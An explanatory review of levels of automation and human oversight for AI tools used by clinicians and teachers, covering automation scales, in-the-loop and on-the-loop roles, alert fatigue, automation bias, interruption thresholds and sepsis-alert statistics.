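# Levels of Automation and Human Oversight in Assistive AI for Clinicians and Educators

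## What assistive AI is and why its autonomy matters

Assistive AI supports a professional who stays responsible for a patient or a learner. Examples include programs that check a doctor's prescriptions against the patient's allergies and programs that draft a teacher's comments on essays. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) contrasts autonomy with assistance, in which a person keeps control of the whole process and hands over only some well-defined parts of it. Autonomy is a matter of degree. A system may need a person's approval at every step, or it may work through many steps while somebody watches and can halt it. Much of the argument about assistive AI is about how much autonomy a system should have for a particular task.

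These systems are already common in medicine. Two thirds of health professionals in a recent American Medical Association study reported using AI in their work, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), and many clinicians wanted more oversight of it.

### The adult, the patient or learner, and the system

Assistive AI involves a responsible adult, a patient or learner, and the AI system. The responsible adult is a doctor, nurse, therapist, teacher or tutor. Some of the research also looks at parents who read or study with their own children, because they face the same difficulties. The patient or learner lives with the results. The system may deal only with the adult, or it may talk to the patient or learner directly.

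That last difference matters because it affects what the professional sees. A prescription checker addresses the doctor, who decides what to pass on, but a chatbot tutor addresses the student, and the teacher may never see the conversation. Ma et al. (2026) warn in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* that such chats can shift control and information away from instructors, who then have to adapt to AI behaviour they cannot easily observe. Instructors may therefore lose professional agency, meaning the professional's actual and felt control over decisions and over the interaction with the patient or learner. Actual and felt control can differ. A therapist may feel in charge of a session that the software is steering, and a teacher may have the authority to stop a program but still feel like a bystander.

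The level of automation is how much of a task the system does without the professional. Researchers have built formal scales for it, but four working arrangements cover most uses of assistive AI in clinics and classrooms.

### Four working arrangements

In the least autonomous form of assistive AI, the professional does the work while the system checks it in the background and warns them when something looks wrong. Suppose a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, to a patient whose potassium is low. The software flags the test result, and the doctor decides what to do. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives this example in its January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. In a classroom, a dashboard might show the teacher that one pupil has been stuck on the same exercise for ten minutes. The teacher can walk over or let the pupil struggle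 a little longer because working through the difficulty is the purpose of the exercise.

The AI can also draft outputs that take effect only after a person accepts each one, an arrangement called case-by-case approval. For example, a radiologist records what a scan shows, the software drafts a summary of the findings, and the radiologist corrects and finalises it. *Clinical AI in Radiology* reports that this kind of review and editing, before anything enters the patient's record, is the most common form of human involvement once radiology AI is in use. Approval can also be very quick, as when an adult reading a story aloud sees a suggested question on a screen and asks it, rewords it or skips it. *StoryBuddy* (2022) presented a chatbot of this kind for parents, and a teacher could use one the same way at story time.

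Under supervised autonomy, a person sets the goals, the system acts towards them, and the person can step in. Most robots that support the mental health of neurodivergent children have instead relied on remote control by a human operator, which is slow and expensive. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) credits Esteban and colleagues with the supervised alternative, in which a therapist, psychologist or teacher gives the robot specific goals and the robot works towards them by itself. For example, a therapist might choose turn-taking as the aim of a session, let the robot pick its own words and gestures, and take over if the child becomes upset. A teacher might tell an AI tutor that the class is to practise adding fractions, with hints but no ready answers, and then walk round the room while the tutor talks to each pupil.

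The most independent arrangement is delegated action, in which the AI acts within set limits and nobody approves each case. The University of York's health care guidance, *Considering human-machine interaction*, gives the example of an insulin pump for intensive care that adjusts the dose as the patient's blood sugar changes. If the pump predicts that it will lose control of the blood sugar, it sounds an alarm that alerts the nurse to take over. This handover is an escalation, meaning that the system passes a case to a person because a rule or its own uncertainty requires it. The prostate-scan reader in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* also escalates, sending uncertain scans to manual review. In teaching, a chatbot may answer students' questions without a tutor present. In the setting that *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026)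 describes, tutors review the chat records and give structured feedback on the AI's answers.

Real products mix these arrangements, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a product is as a whole. York's pump requires approval in the form of a doctor's electronic medication order, though a nurse can manually bypass this requirement when the doctor has given the order verbally. The pump then adjusts the dose on its own. When it is only 70% confident that the patient needs a different dosing scale, it makes the change and displays a warning that it is uncertain.

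### Gates and switches

People often use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines both by cause and effect. A human is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process runs by itself but the person can prevent, change or override its output. Someone whose signature is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routine the signing has become. If the same person instead has a short window to veto the output, they are on the loop, because the output goes ahead if nobody does anything.

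By these definitions, the radiologist who must finalise the summary is in the loop, while the therapist beside the robot and the tutor who reads last night's chats are on the loop. The tutor has much less power over any single answer, because the students have already read it and feedback can only improve later ones. For Baum and Laux, a person who sets the system's boundaries beforehand and can revise them based on its behaviour is also on the loop. Other writers use "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk.

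Warnings do not fit the vocabulary neatly. The doctor who prescribes digoxin is in the loop, since there is no prescription without a doctor, but the software has taken over the corrective role by checking the doctor's decision for mistakes.

### Disruption against control

Each arrangement asks somebody to break off what they are doing at some point, and the interruption can run in either direction.

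When the AI interrupts the adult, the risk is alert fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings after too many that were not useful. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US government health agency, explains that most alerts from hospital ordering systems have no clinical consequence, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them. But this habit spreads to the few alerts that warn of serious harm. The number of warnings can be very large, with monitors in one hospital's intensive care units giving 187 per patient per day.

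An override is a professional's decision to reject or replace an AI system's output. It may take a single click, but dealing with the consequences may be harder. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, and the doctor may be liable for the delay if the tool turns out to be right.

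The main harm of an interruption in a lesson or therapy session is lost attention. While an adult reads a suggested question, they aren't listening to the child. *StoryBuddy* argues that coordination would be much harder if the system told the story and the parent had to choose questions while keeping up with it. The timing of interruptions matters as much as their number. Parents in *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026) wanted light prompts at exactly the right moment, and one mother doubted that she would listen even to a real person when she was about to lose her temper. Students in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) were open to an AI tutor that offers help unasked, but they expected the interruptions to have drawbacks and mostly preferred small hints first, with more only as needed.

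Fewer interruptions make work smoother but also let errors through. The main reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output, or its lack of an alert, over contrary evidence. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, as when a doctor withdraws a suitable drug because of a false alarm. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug combination that the software also missed. An experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds. In a classroom, a teacher might pass on a wrong mark because the AI proposed it, or miss a pupil in difficulty because the dashboard showed nothing unusual. Clinicians and teachers who seldom step in also gradually lose track of what the system is doing, and lose some of the skill they would need to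 take over.

A hospital or school can gain control by tolerating more interruptions, but past some point extra interruptions reduce control. A doctor who dismisses a hundred trivial alerts is likely to dismiss a serious one too. Approval has the same weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. Under lighter supervision, people watching for exceptions become less vigilant over time, and people reviewing results in bulk discover harm to an individual late.

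The usual proposal is to give higher-stakes decisions more human attention. The EDPS (2026), the European Union's data protection supervisor, wants more formal and robust oversight where automated decisions carry high risk and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. Graded alerts apply this idea to warnings by interrupting the user more forcefully when the suspected problem is more serious. Urgent decisions remain awkward under any such scheme, because the moments when a mistake would do the most harm are often the ones that leave the least time to check. The FDA notes that automation bias increases when a situation demands quick action, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

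### Why presence is not oversight

Oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what the system does. A hospital can put a doctor in front of every AI output without giving the doctor that ability. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and judges it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that test, a person's presence alone adds no protection. Gaube and colleagues think bad oversight can be worse than useless, because it creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm.

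Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a commentary in which Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for human oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. A person may meet some of these conditions but not others. A radiologist with a long queue of drafts may know the system well but have no time to assess its outputs, and a teaching assistant may spot a chatbot's mistake at once but have no authority to switch it off. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and bring the system to a safe halt.

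Baum and Laux raise a subtler problem, independence. Two people who hold the same position can differ in whether they form their judgement separately from the system or through it. A teacher who reads only the AI's summary of a student's chat has little to check the summary against, even with full power to act. Similarly, under the FDA's guidance, software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other things, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The agency does not accept that they can do so when a decision is critical and urgent.

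*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* holds that a patient should be able to question an AI-based recommendation and obtain human review or a further clinical assessment. This right is of little use if the reviewer simply repeats the system's output.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon et al. object that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already at the limits of their time and attention. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, as reported in The Regulatory Review, thinks current oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on the human in the loop. The critics have good reason to deny that an approval step guarantees safety, but whether patients would be safer without one depends on how many errors reviewers catch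 and what would replace their review.

The answer may also vary by place. In a *Lancet* article excerpted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries care for very large numbers of patients with little time and few diagnostic resources. A safeguard that assumes a doctor always has time to check is unrealistic there, and they suggest it may even add to the risk.

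## Scales for the level of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control submersibles and their mechanical arms from a distance when a computer does part of the work. They described the possible divisions of labour as ten levels. Later writers mostly use the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which runs roughly as follows:

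1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
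9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts alone, whatever the person wants.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight because it moves the person from "in the loop" to "on the loop", in Baum and Laux's terms. If a therapist leaves her desk for an hour, a level 5 system waits until she returns, but a level 6 system goes ahead without her.

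The numbered levels in the list do not all describe the same thing. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 and above mostly concern what the person hears afterwards. Software that only gathers or interprets information hardly fits the list. For example, a program that marks a shadow on an X-ray does not choose an action, but a doctor may miss a tumour because the program missed it.

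### Rating four functions separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A ground proximity warning system, one of their examples, senses that an aircraft is flying towards the ground and alerts the pilots. The system does a great deal of sensing and calculating, but the pilots still fly the plane.

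A real system from executive coaching shows how uneven the ratings can be. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, which uses anomaly detection to pick out unusual moments in a coaching session for the coach to interpret. The paper rates REsCUE at level 10 for both acquiring and analysing information, and at level 1 for both choosing and carrying out an action. An average of 5.5 would describe none of these functions. (The numbers also lose some of their literal meaning here. It is hard to say what a veto would be when the software is only recording.)

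The model of 2000 also included criteria for choosing a level. Designers should first consider how a level would affect the person's performance, including their workload, grasp of the situation, readiness to check the automation and skills. Then they should consider how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. They may try a different level depending on the answers. A school might let software mark spelling quizzes with little checking, since the marking is reliable and a wrong mark is easy to correct. It would have much less reason to let software decide which pupils repeat a year.

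REsCUE leaves the interpretation of a client's behaviour to the coach, on the reasoning that coaches do this well and software does it unreliably. The paper attributes the coaches' favourable reception of the tool to this division of labour. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the same system would have done worse with a higher level of decision automation.

### Scales for medicine, teaching and therapy

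The professions have since built scales of their own, and for different purposes. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that insurers use to track and pay for medical services in the United States. In January 2022 it added a taxonomy of AI to them, which Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain. The taxonomy has three categories:

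- **Assistive** software detects something clinically relevant that a doctor might otherwise miss, such as a suspicious area on a scan. The doctor still does all the analysis, so the work doesn't shrink.
- **Augmentative** software analyses or measures, as when a program estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The doctor interprets the number.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. The example is a retinal examination for diabetic eye disease.

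A device counts as "autonomous" here if it does the interpreting, even if it has no power to act. The category has three sublevels. At the lowest, the device offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a clinician has to put them into effect. At the middle sublevel, the device initiates them but provides an alert or a chance to override. At the highest, it initiates them without any action from the clinician, who has to step in to intervene. Frank and colleagues describe the lowest sublevel inconsistently. Their summary table lists only interpretation, while their text also includes offering management options.

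The AMA's workgroup wanted categories that would support fair payment, so the scheme compares the machine's work with the doctor's. Frank and colleagues point out that complicated AI output may increase the doctor's work. The categories were a reasonable way to decide what to pay for, but a hospital will need other information to decide how closely to watch a device.

In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), the education researcher Inge Molenaar adapted the car industry's six levels of self-driving for classrooms. At level 0, the teacher controls everything. At level 1, teacher assistance, the technology supplies materials and information, such as a dashboard of right and wrong answers, but controls nothing. At level 2, partial automation, the teacher hands over specific tasks. For example, Snappet, a program for practising school subjects, can choose maths problems for each pupil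 or give feedback on an answer while the teacher still monitors it fully.

Cognitive Tutor, Molenaar's example of level 3 (conditional automation), chooses the problems and comments on every step of a solution. Software at this level must also detect when it cannot handle a situation and notify the teacher, for instance when a student progresses more slowly than expected. At level 4, the technology controls learning within one subject, and the teacher does not usually need to control or monitor it. MathSpring, which provides instruction and practice and guides students in choosing goals, is close to level 4. Level 5 extends this control to every subject and situation. Molenaar doubts that full automation suits education and asks what it would mean for teachers' responsibility.

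Her scheme is clearest where it separates control from monitoring, since a teacher can give up control and still monitor. The border between levels 2 and 3 is vaguer because it depends largely on how many tasks the software has taken over.

Molenaar also breaks personalised learning into the abilities to detect, diagnose and act. Software for early readers can detect a child's speech as they read aloud. It can diagnose how their reading is developing by using the letters they recognise and how quickly they decode longer words. Acting means determining what would help next. The first two abilities match acquiring and analysing information in the 2000 model. However, "act" covers both choosing a step and taking it, and any approval by the teacher has to come between the two.

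Psychotherapy has several competing schemes. *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (2024) also borrowed from the levels of automation for cars and proposed three stages: assistive, collaborative and fully autonomous. Zac Imel and colleagues then set out four categories in *A framework for automation in psychotherapy* (2025; in print 2026). In category A, people write all the material and an algorithm selects what to show the patient. In B, the AI evaluates human therapists, for example by summarising a session and giving feedback. In C, it assists therapists by suggesting, for example, that they show more empathy or ask about something the client has just said. In D, the AI generates the therapy and delivers it directly, under varying degrees of human supervision.

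The lettered categories show where the patient's words come from and where they go, but they don't rank systems by level of automation. A scripted chatbot in category A may talk to a patient with no therapist present, while the patient may never encounter the evaluating software in category B. *The Therabot Is In*, a teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, lists clinical risk, the evidence, the complexity of the judgement and the availability of human backup as factors in choosing among the categories.

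### The clinical gradient from A0 to A4

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research, November 2026) proposes the newest of these scales and the one that deals most directly with permission. Its five levels of clinical autonomy are informational support (A0), advice (A1), human-confirmed execution (A2), bounded delegated action (A3) and adaptive autonomous management (A4). Each level applies to a "task-action pair" within a particular workflow, so the same software can have one level for renewing a prescription and another for changing the dose. The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case.

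The first important boundary is between A1 and A2, where the system starts preparing actions that are ready to execute. At A1, the software might advise a doctor to consider an antibiotic. The doctor then has to open the ordering system, choose the drug and enter the dose, and any of these steps may prompt second thoughts. At A2, the finished order is already on the screen, and the doctor can release it with one click. The doctor has the same formal power as at A1, but no longer has to go through the steps between receiving the advice and acting on it.

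Liu and Liu therefore require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Authorisation is not explicit if a doctor merely lets a countdown run out, not informed if the doctor signs without seeing the relevant facts, and not specific if one button approves the whole morning's orders together. By this standard, a system with a badly designed approval screen may not meet A2 even though a person clicks every time.

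The second boundary is between A2 and A3. At A3, the system may act without authorisation for each case, within limits that a clinician or hospital has approved in advance. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is one attempt to move from A2 to A3. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes the same distinction between drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously. It also argues that human oversight is most useful before a serious or irreversible action, and less useful as a nominal review at the end.

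The two boundaries match the old ten levels well. Level 5, where the system acts only after a person approves, corresponds to A2. A level 6 system, which acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time, is already at A3 because nobody has explicitly authorised the case. Liu and Liu would add a record of what the system may do and a safety case that ties its authority to evidence. They don't treat A4 as a goal, and they accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

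### One speech-therapy tool on five scales

A hypothetical tool illustrates how these scales work. A speech therapist gives a six-year-old boy who says "wabbit" for "rabbit" a tablet program to use at home between weekly sessions. He reads twenty words aloud, and the program scores each "r" and reports the percentage correct to the therapist. It then picks the next exercise from a bank written by therapists, starts it immediately, and notifies the therapist of its choice. Once a week it drafts a progress message to the boy's parents, which goes out only if the therapist presses "send".

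The table gives one reasonable set of ratings.

| Scale | Scoring the words | Picking the next exercise | Writing to the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, applied to four functions | 10 for acquiring and analysing information | 7 for choosing an action | 5 for choosing an action |
| AMA categories | Augmentative | Autonomous, middle or highest sublevel | No clear place |
| Molenaar's levels | 1 | 2 or 3 | No clear place |
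| Psychotherapy categories | No clear place | A | C |
| Clinical gradient | A0 | A3 | A2 |

The tool in the bottom row informs, acts alone and waits for approval, all in the same week. Any one label would be wrong about at least two of its three jobs. With some justification, a seller could call the tool "human-approved" because of the message to the parents, and a critic could call it autonomous because of the exercises.

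The columns are a bigger problem. Picking the next exercise falls in the first psychotherapy category because people wrote the exercises, but in the AMA's most independent category because the software makes the clinical choice. Scoring doesn't fit anywhere in the psychotherapy scheme, which has a category for evaluating the therapist (B) but none for evaluating the patient. The rating on Molenaar's scale depends on what else the program does. A program that only picks exercises resembles Snappet, but one that also comments on every attempt and calls in the therapist when the boy gets stuck looks more like Cognitive Tutor.

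A small design change can alter the tool's rating on one scale but not on another. If the therapist had to approve each exercise before it started, the tool would drop from A3 to A2 and from level 7 to level 5, but it would stay in psychotherapy category A because the exercises would have the same authors. If the tool instead composed its own practice sentences and still started them unasked, its psychotherapy category would change from A to D, but the clinical gradient would still rate it A3 as long as it stayed within its permitted limits. Neither of these last two scales is enough on its own to determine which change is more dangerous for the boy.

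*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) treats mixed products the same way, rating each function rather than the whole device. It places the turning point at level 3, where software first acts on the clinical environment. Unlike the speech tool's ratings, it also considers whether an action can be undone. Software that plans the stages of a clear tooth aligner and software that guides the drilling of bone may have similar autonomy, but the dentist can revise the aligner plan. Similarly, a badly chosen exercise from the speech tool is easier to reverse than a tactless message to the parents.

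### What a single number leaves out

Rating each job separately fixes the problem of mixed products, but critics of levels also object that a number doesn't show who sets the goals, who can stop the system or who is responsible for the result. In one clinic that uses the speech tool, the therapist chose the "r" sound as the goal, can block an exercise from her phone and has agreed in writing to be responsible for the programme. In another, the software chose the sound, only the clinic's manager can switch it off, and nobody has settled who is responsible if the boy spends a month on the wrong exercises. Both clinics would ordinarily rate the tool at A3, because in both it picks exercises without approval.

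A strict rater might move the second clinic's tool to A4 because it sets its own goals, but the off switch and the missing responsibility would not affect the rating. Liu and Liu describe further features, such as a system's influence on decisions and how far ahead it acts, but the level depends on execution and authorisation. The objection is therefore right about goals, stopping and accountability, but weaker about approval, because the better scales measure it.

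One reply is to report several dimensions. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that work with clinicians, recommends reporting four: the robot's ability to sense, plan and act; the kind of advice the AI can give; how much of the work runs without a person's constant attention; and who chooses the goals, approves risky steps, can overrule the system and is responsible for the outcome. The two speech clinics would look alike on the first two dimensions and very different on the last.

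Wu and colleagues then go back to four labels, from low to high autonomy, which partly undoes this. In their scheme, more human intervention lowers the level of autonomy and more robotic competence raises it, so a capable robot under close supervision could get the same label as a simpler one that works alone. Their rubric is more useful where it links the human role to things a hospital can measure. If a person must approve recommendations, the hospital should look at false alarms and agreement with clinicians' diagnoses. If a person only sets goals and supervises, it should count how often someone intervenes and how often the robot makes a safety stop.

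Even a full profile of a system's autonomy omits the stakes of its use. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* places companion robots for long-term rehabilitation at high autonomy and most surgical robots at low to assistant autonomy, but few people would conclude that companion robots are more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* treats autonomy and impact as separate axes. In its example, a tool that explains consent to people in a trial needs much stricter checks than one that summarises administrative documents for internal use, even though both have the same level of autonomy.

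Another reply is to define the levels by the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five, in which the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. It illustrates every level with the same request for research on the economic effects of generative AI, made to an agent (an AI program that can use tools such as a web browser) whose model and tools stay the same.

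When the user is an operator, they plan the research and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and the two divide the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads. The user can comment, ask for changes and pause the work, but may have no way to take control or edit the output. Readers learn much more about stopping the system from this description than from "level 3" alone.

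Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a simple calculator program can run unsupervised. Other scales separate the two less clearly. The five stages in *AI Agents Are Coming*, a taxonomy for psychiatry and counselling, rise from knowledge tests to systems technically capable of conducting therapy alone, but a clinic could buy a system at the top stage and still require a therapist to approve every reply. In *BehaviorSFT*, Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025) tie their six healthcare levels to proactivity. From level 3 upwards, an agent should raise concerns without being asked, but a prescription checker can do this without being able to change a prescription.

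The role-based scale is difficult to apply in clinics and classrooms because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. For the speech tool, that may well be the boy who taps "start", and his power to pause the program doesn't show whether the therapist can pause it. A role-based rating for assistive AI would need at least two entries, one for the professional and one for the patient or learner. It would also need a separate line for accountability, because someone with the role of observer may be legally responsible for everything they observe.

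### Agreement between raters, and levels as a design guide

A scale is little use to a regulator or a school if two competent people give the same tool different levels. To measure agreement, several raters independently classify the same tasks, and a statistic such as Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance. If two raters agree on 70% of tasks and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

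Two of the clinical scales from 2026 were published without such a test. Liu and Liu list agreement on classification among the things that independent evaluation must still assess, and Shujaat states that the dental framework has had neither empirical validation nor a formal consensus process. Shujaat puts software that designs a surgical guide, subject to the dentist's approval, at level 2, and a workflow that automatically sends the approved design parameters for fabrication at level 3. Raters could easily disagree about a product that does both, and Shujaat acknowledges that examples may span neighbouring levels. The A2–A3 boundary should be easier to apply because raters can check whether the software waits for a person, though they may still disagree about whether a hurried click is informed.

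Even if people agreed on the levels, they would not be a good guide to design. Levels encourage designers to aim for more automation, and they suggest that every gain in automation takes away some human control. The speech tool's scoring, which is almost fully automated, is a counterexample. It gives the therapist a record of practice at home that she would otherwise not have, so she can correct the programme sooner.

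Researchers also doubt whether levels predict how people behave. In a reply to a critique by their colleague David Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real workplaces face. The criteria of 2000 are open to this criticism because designers who use them must predict how a level will affect workload and attention. With the speech tool at level 7, the therapist always gets a note about each new exercise, but whether she reads it may depend more on how many other children she is treating that week than on the level.

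## When and how often the AI should interrupt

Every warning, even a correct one, takes some of the professional's attention, so designers need a way to decide which warnings are worth sending. The standard method comes from research on an email assistant.

### The interruption rule

In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start an action. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: acting or not acting when the user wants help, and acting or not acting when the user doesn't. The program should act when the expected value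 of acting exceeds that of doing nothing.

The same comparison works for warnings to a professional. Let p be the probability that the professional is making an error, H the harm that the error would do, a the probability that the professional heeds the warning, and C the cost of the interruption. The professional pays C every time. The warning prevents harm only if there is an error and the professional acts on the warning, so its average benefit is p × a × H. The AI should therefore interrupt when

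p × a × H > C, which is the same as p > C / (a × H).

Software should interrupt when the chance of an error exceeds a threshold, which Horvitz calls p*. Suppose a harmful prescription is 50 times as bad as the time and attention a doctor loses to an interruption, and the doctor heeds 80% of warnings. The threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. If the doctor heeds only 20% of warnings, it rises to 10%. Software that sees a 5% chance of an error should therefore interrupt the first doctor but not the second, even if the patient and the drug are the same.

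False warnings add to alert fatigue, which raises the threshold for interrupting. Horvitz's calculation omits this effect because it covers only one offer of help at a time. Suppose that one more false alert lowers the chance that the doctor heeds each later alert by a tenth of a percentage point, and that the software has 20 real errors still to flag. The lost protection is 0.001 × 50 × 20, or 1 unit, which equals the harm from the interruption itself, so the first doctor's threshold roughly doubles. A hospital that chooses its threshold during a short trial, while the alerts are new and everybody reads them, will probably set it too low.

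Nobody knows these quantities exactly, and there is no natural way to weigh harm to a patient against a doctor's time. LookOut let users enter their own values or simply choose the thresholds. Choosing a threshold still implies a trade-off. A hospital that interrupts only when there is at least a 10% chance of an error is treating a warning about a real error as worth ten interruptions.

The threshold also depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and that not getting help is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. A doctor in an emergency department may be both concentrating and in a hurry, so the AI should not simply interrupt busy people less.

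LookOut could also ask the user before opening the calendar, a middle course between acting and doing nothing. A needless question annoys the user less than a needless calendar window, but when the user does want the calendar, asking helps less than opening it. The program therefore had two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting. A clinical tool could similarly put a coloured mark beside a prescription and keep pop-ups for more probable or more serious errors. The traffic-light tool used in Kenyan clinics is a version of this.

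### Why most warnings about rare problems are false

Three measures describe how well a warning system works. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that it flags. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves alone. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. Professionals mostly experience the last measure, which depends heavily on how common the problem is.

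The table compares two settings of a warning system on 1,000 hypothetical cases, of which 20 (2%) have the problem and 980 do not.

| | 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 60% sensitivity, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 20 |
| All alerts | 114 | about 32 |
| Missed problems | 4 | 8 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 38% |

The more sensitive setting catches four more problems but produces about 82 more alerts, so only about 5% of the additional alerts are correct. Whether the extra alerts are worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed problems would cause. Catching four more cases of a deadly infection could justify 82 short interruptions, but finding four more chances to suggest a cheaper drug would not.

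The comparison also assumes that professionals heed alerts equally often at both settings. If doctors heed 80% of alerts at the stricter setting and 50% at the more sensitive one, the stricter setting prevents 9.6 errors and the more sensitive one only 8. The more sensitive setting prevents fewer errors whenever doctors heed its alerts less than three quarters as often as they heed those from the stricter setting.

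When a problem is common, a much larger share of alerts are correct. In a class of 30 where six pupils are stuck, software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce about seven alerts on average, of which about five would be right. A teacher might find it very useful, but a doctor using equally accurate software for a rare disease would find it a nuisance because most of its alerts would be false.

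Sepsis prediction is a real example. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours, so many American hospitals use software to predict it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It compared the systems at the alert threshold where the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis in each. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model flagged 4% of the patients who didn't, yet only 20% of all flagged patients had sepsis. At the University of Michigan, sepsis was more common, at 4.1%, but the model flagged 17% of the patients without it, and only 13% of all flagged patients had sepsis.

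The threshold score for 60% sensitivity was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, although every site had tuned the model on its own past patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive predictive value for the same model of 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. A hospital buying such software should ask for both figures, because a nurse who gets repeated alerts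 about one patient has to deal with each of them. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing the model for eight hours after an alert substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

### Medication alerts and repetition

Doctors override most drug warnings, and many of these overrides are justified. An older review found override rates of 49% to 96%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) still reports rates above 90%.

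*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) has the most detailed figures on repetition, though they are now old. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and nearly 1,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

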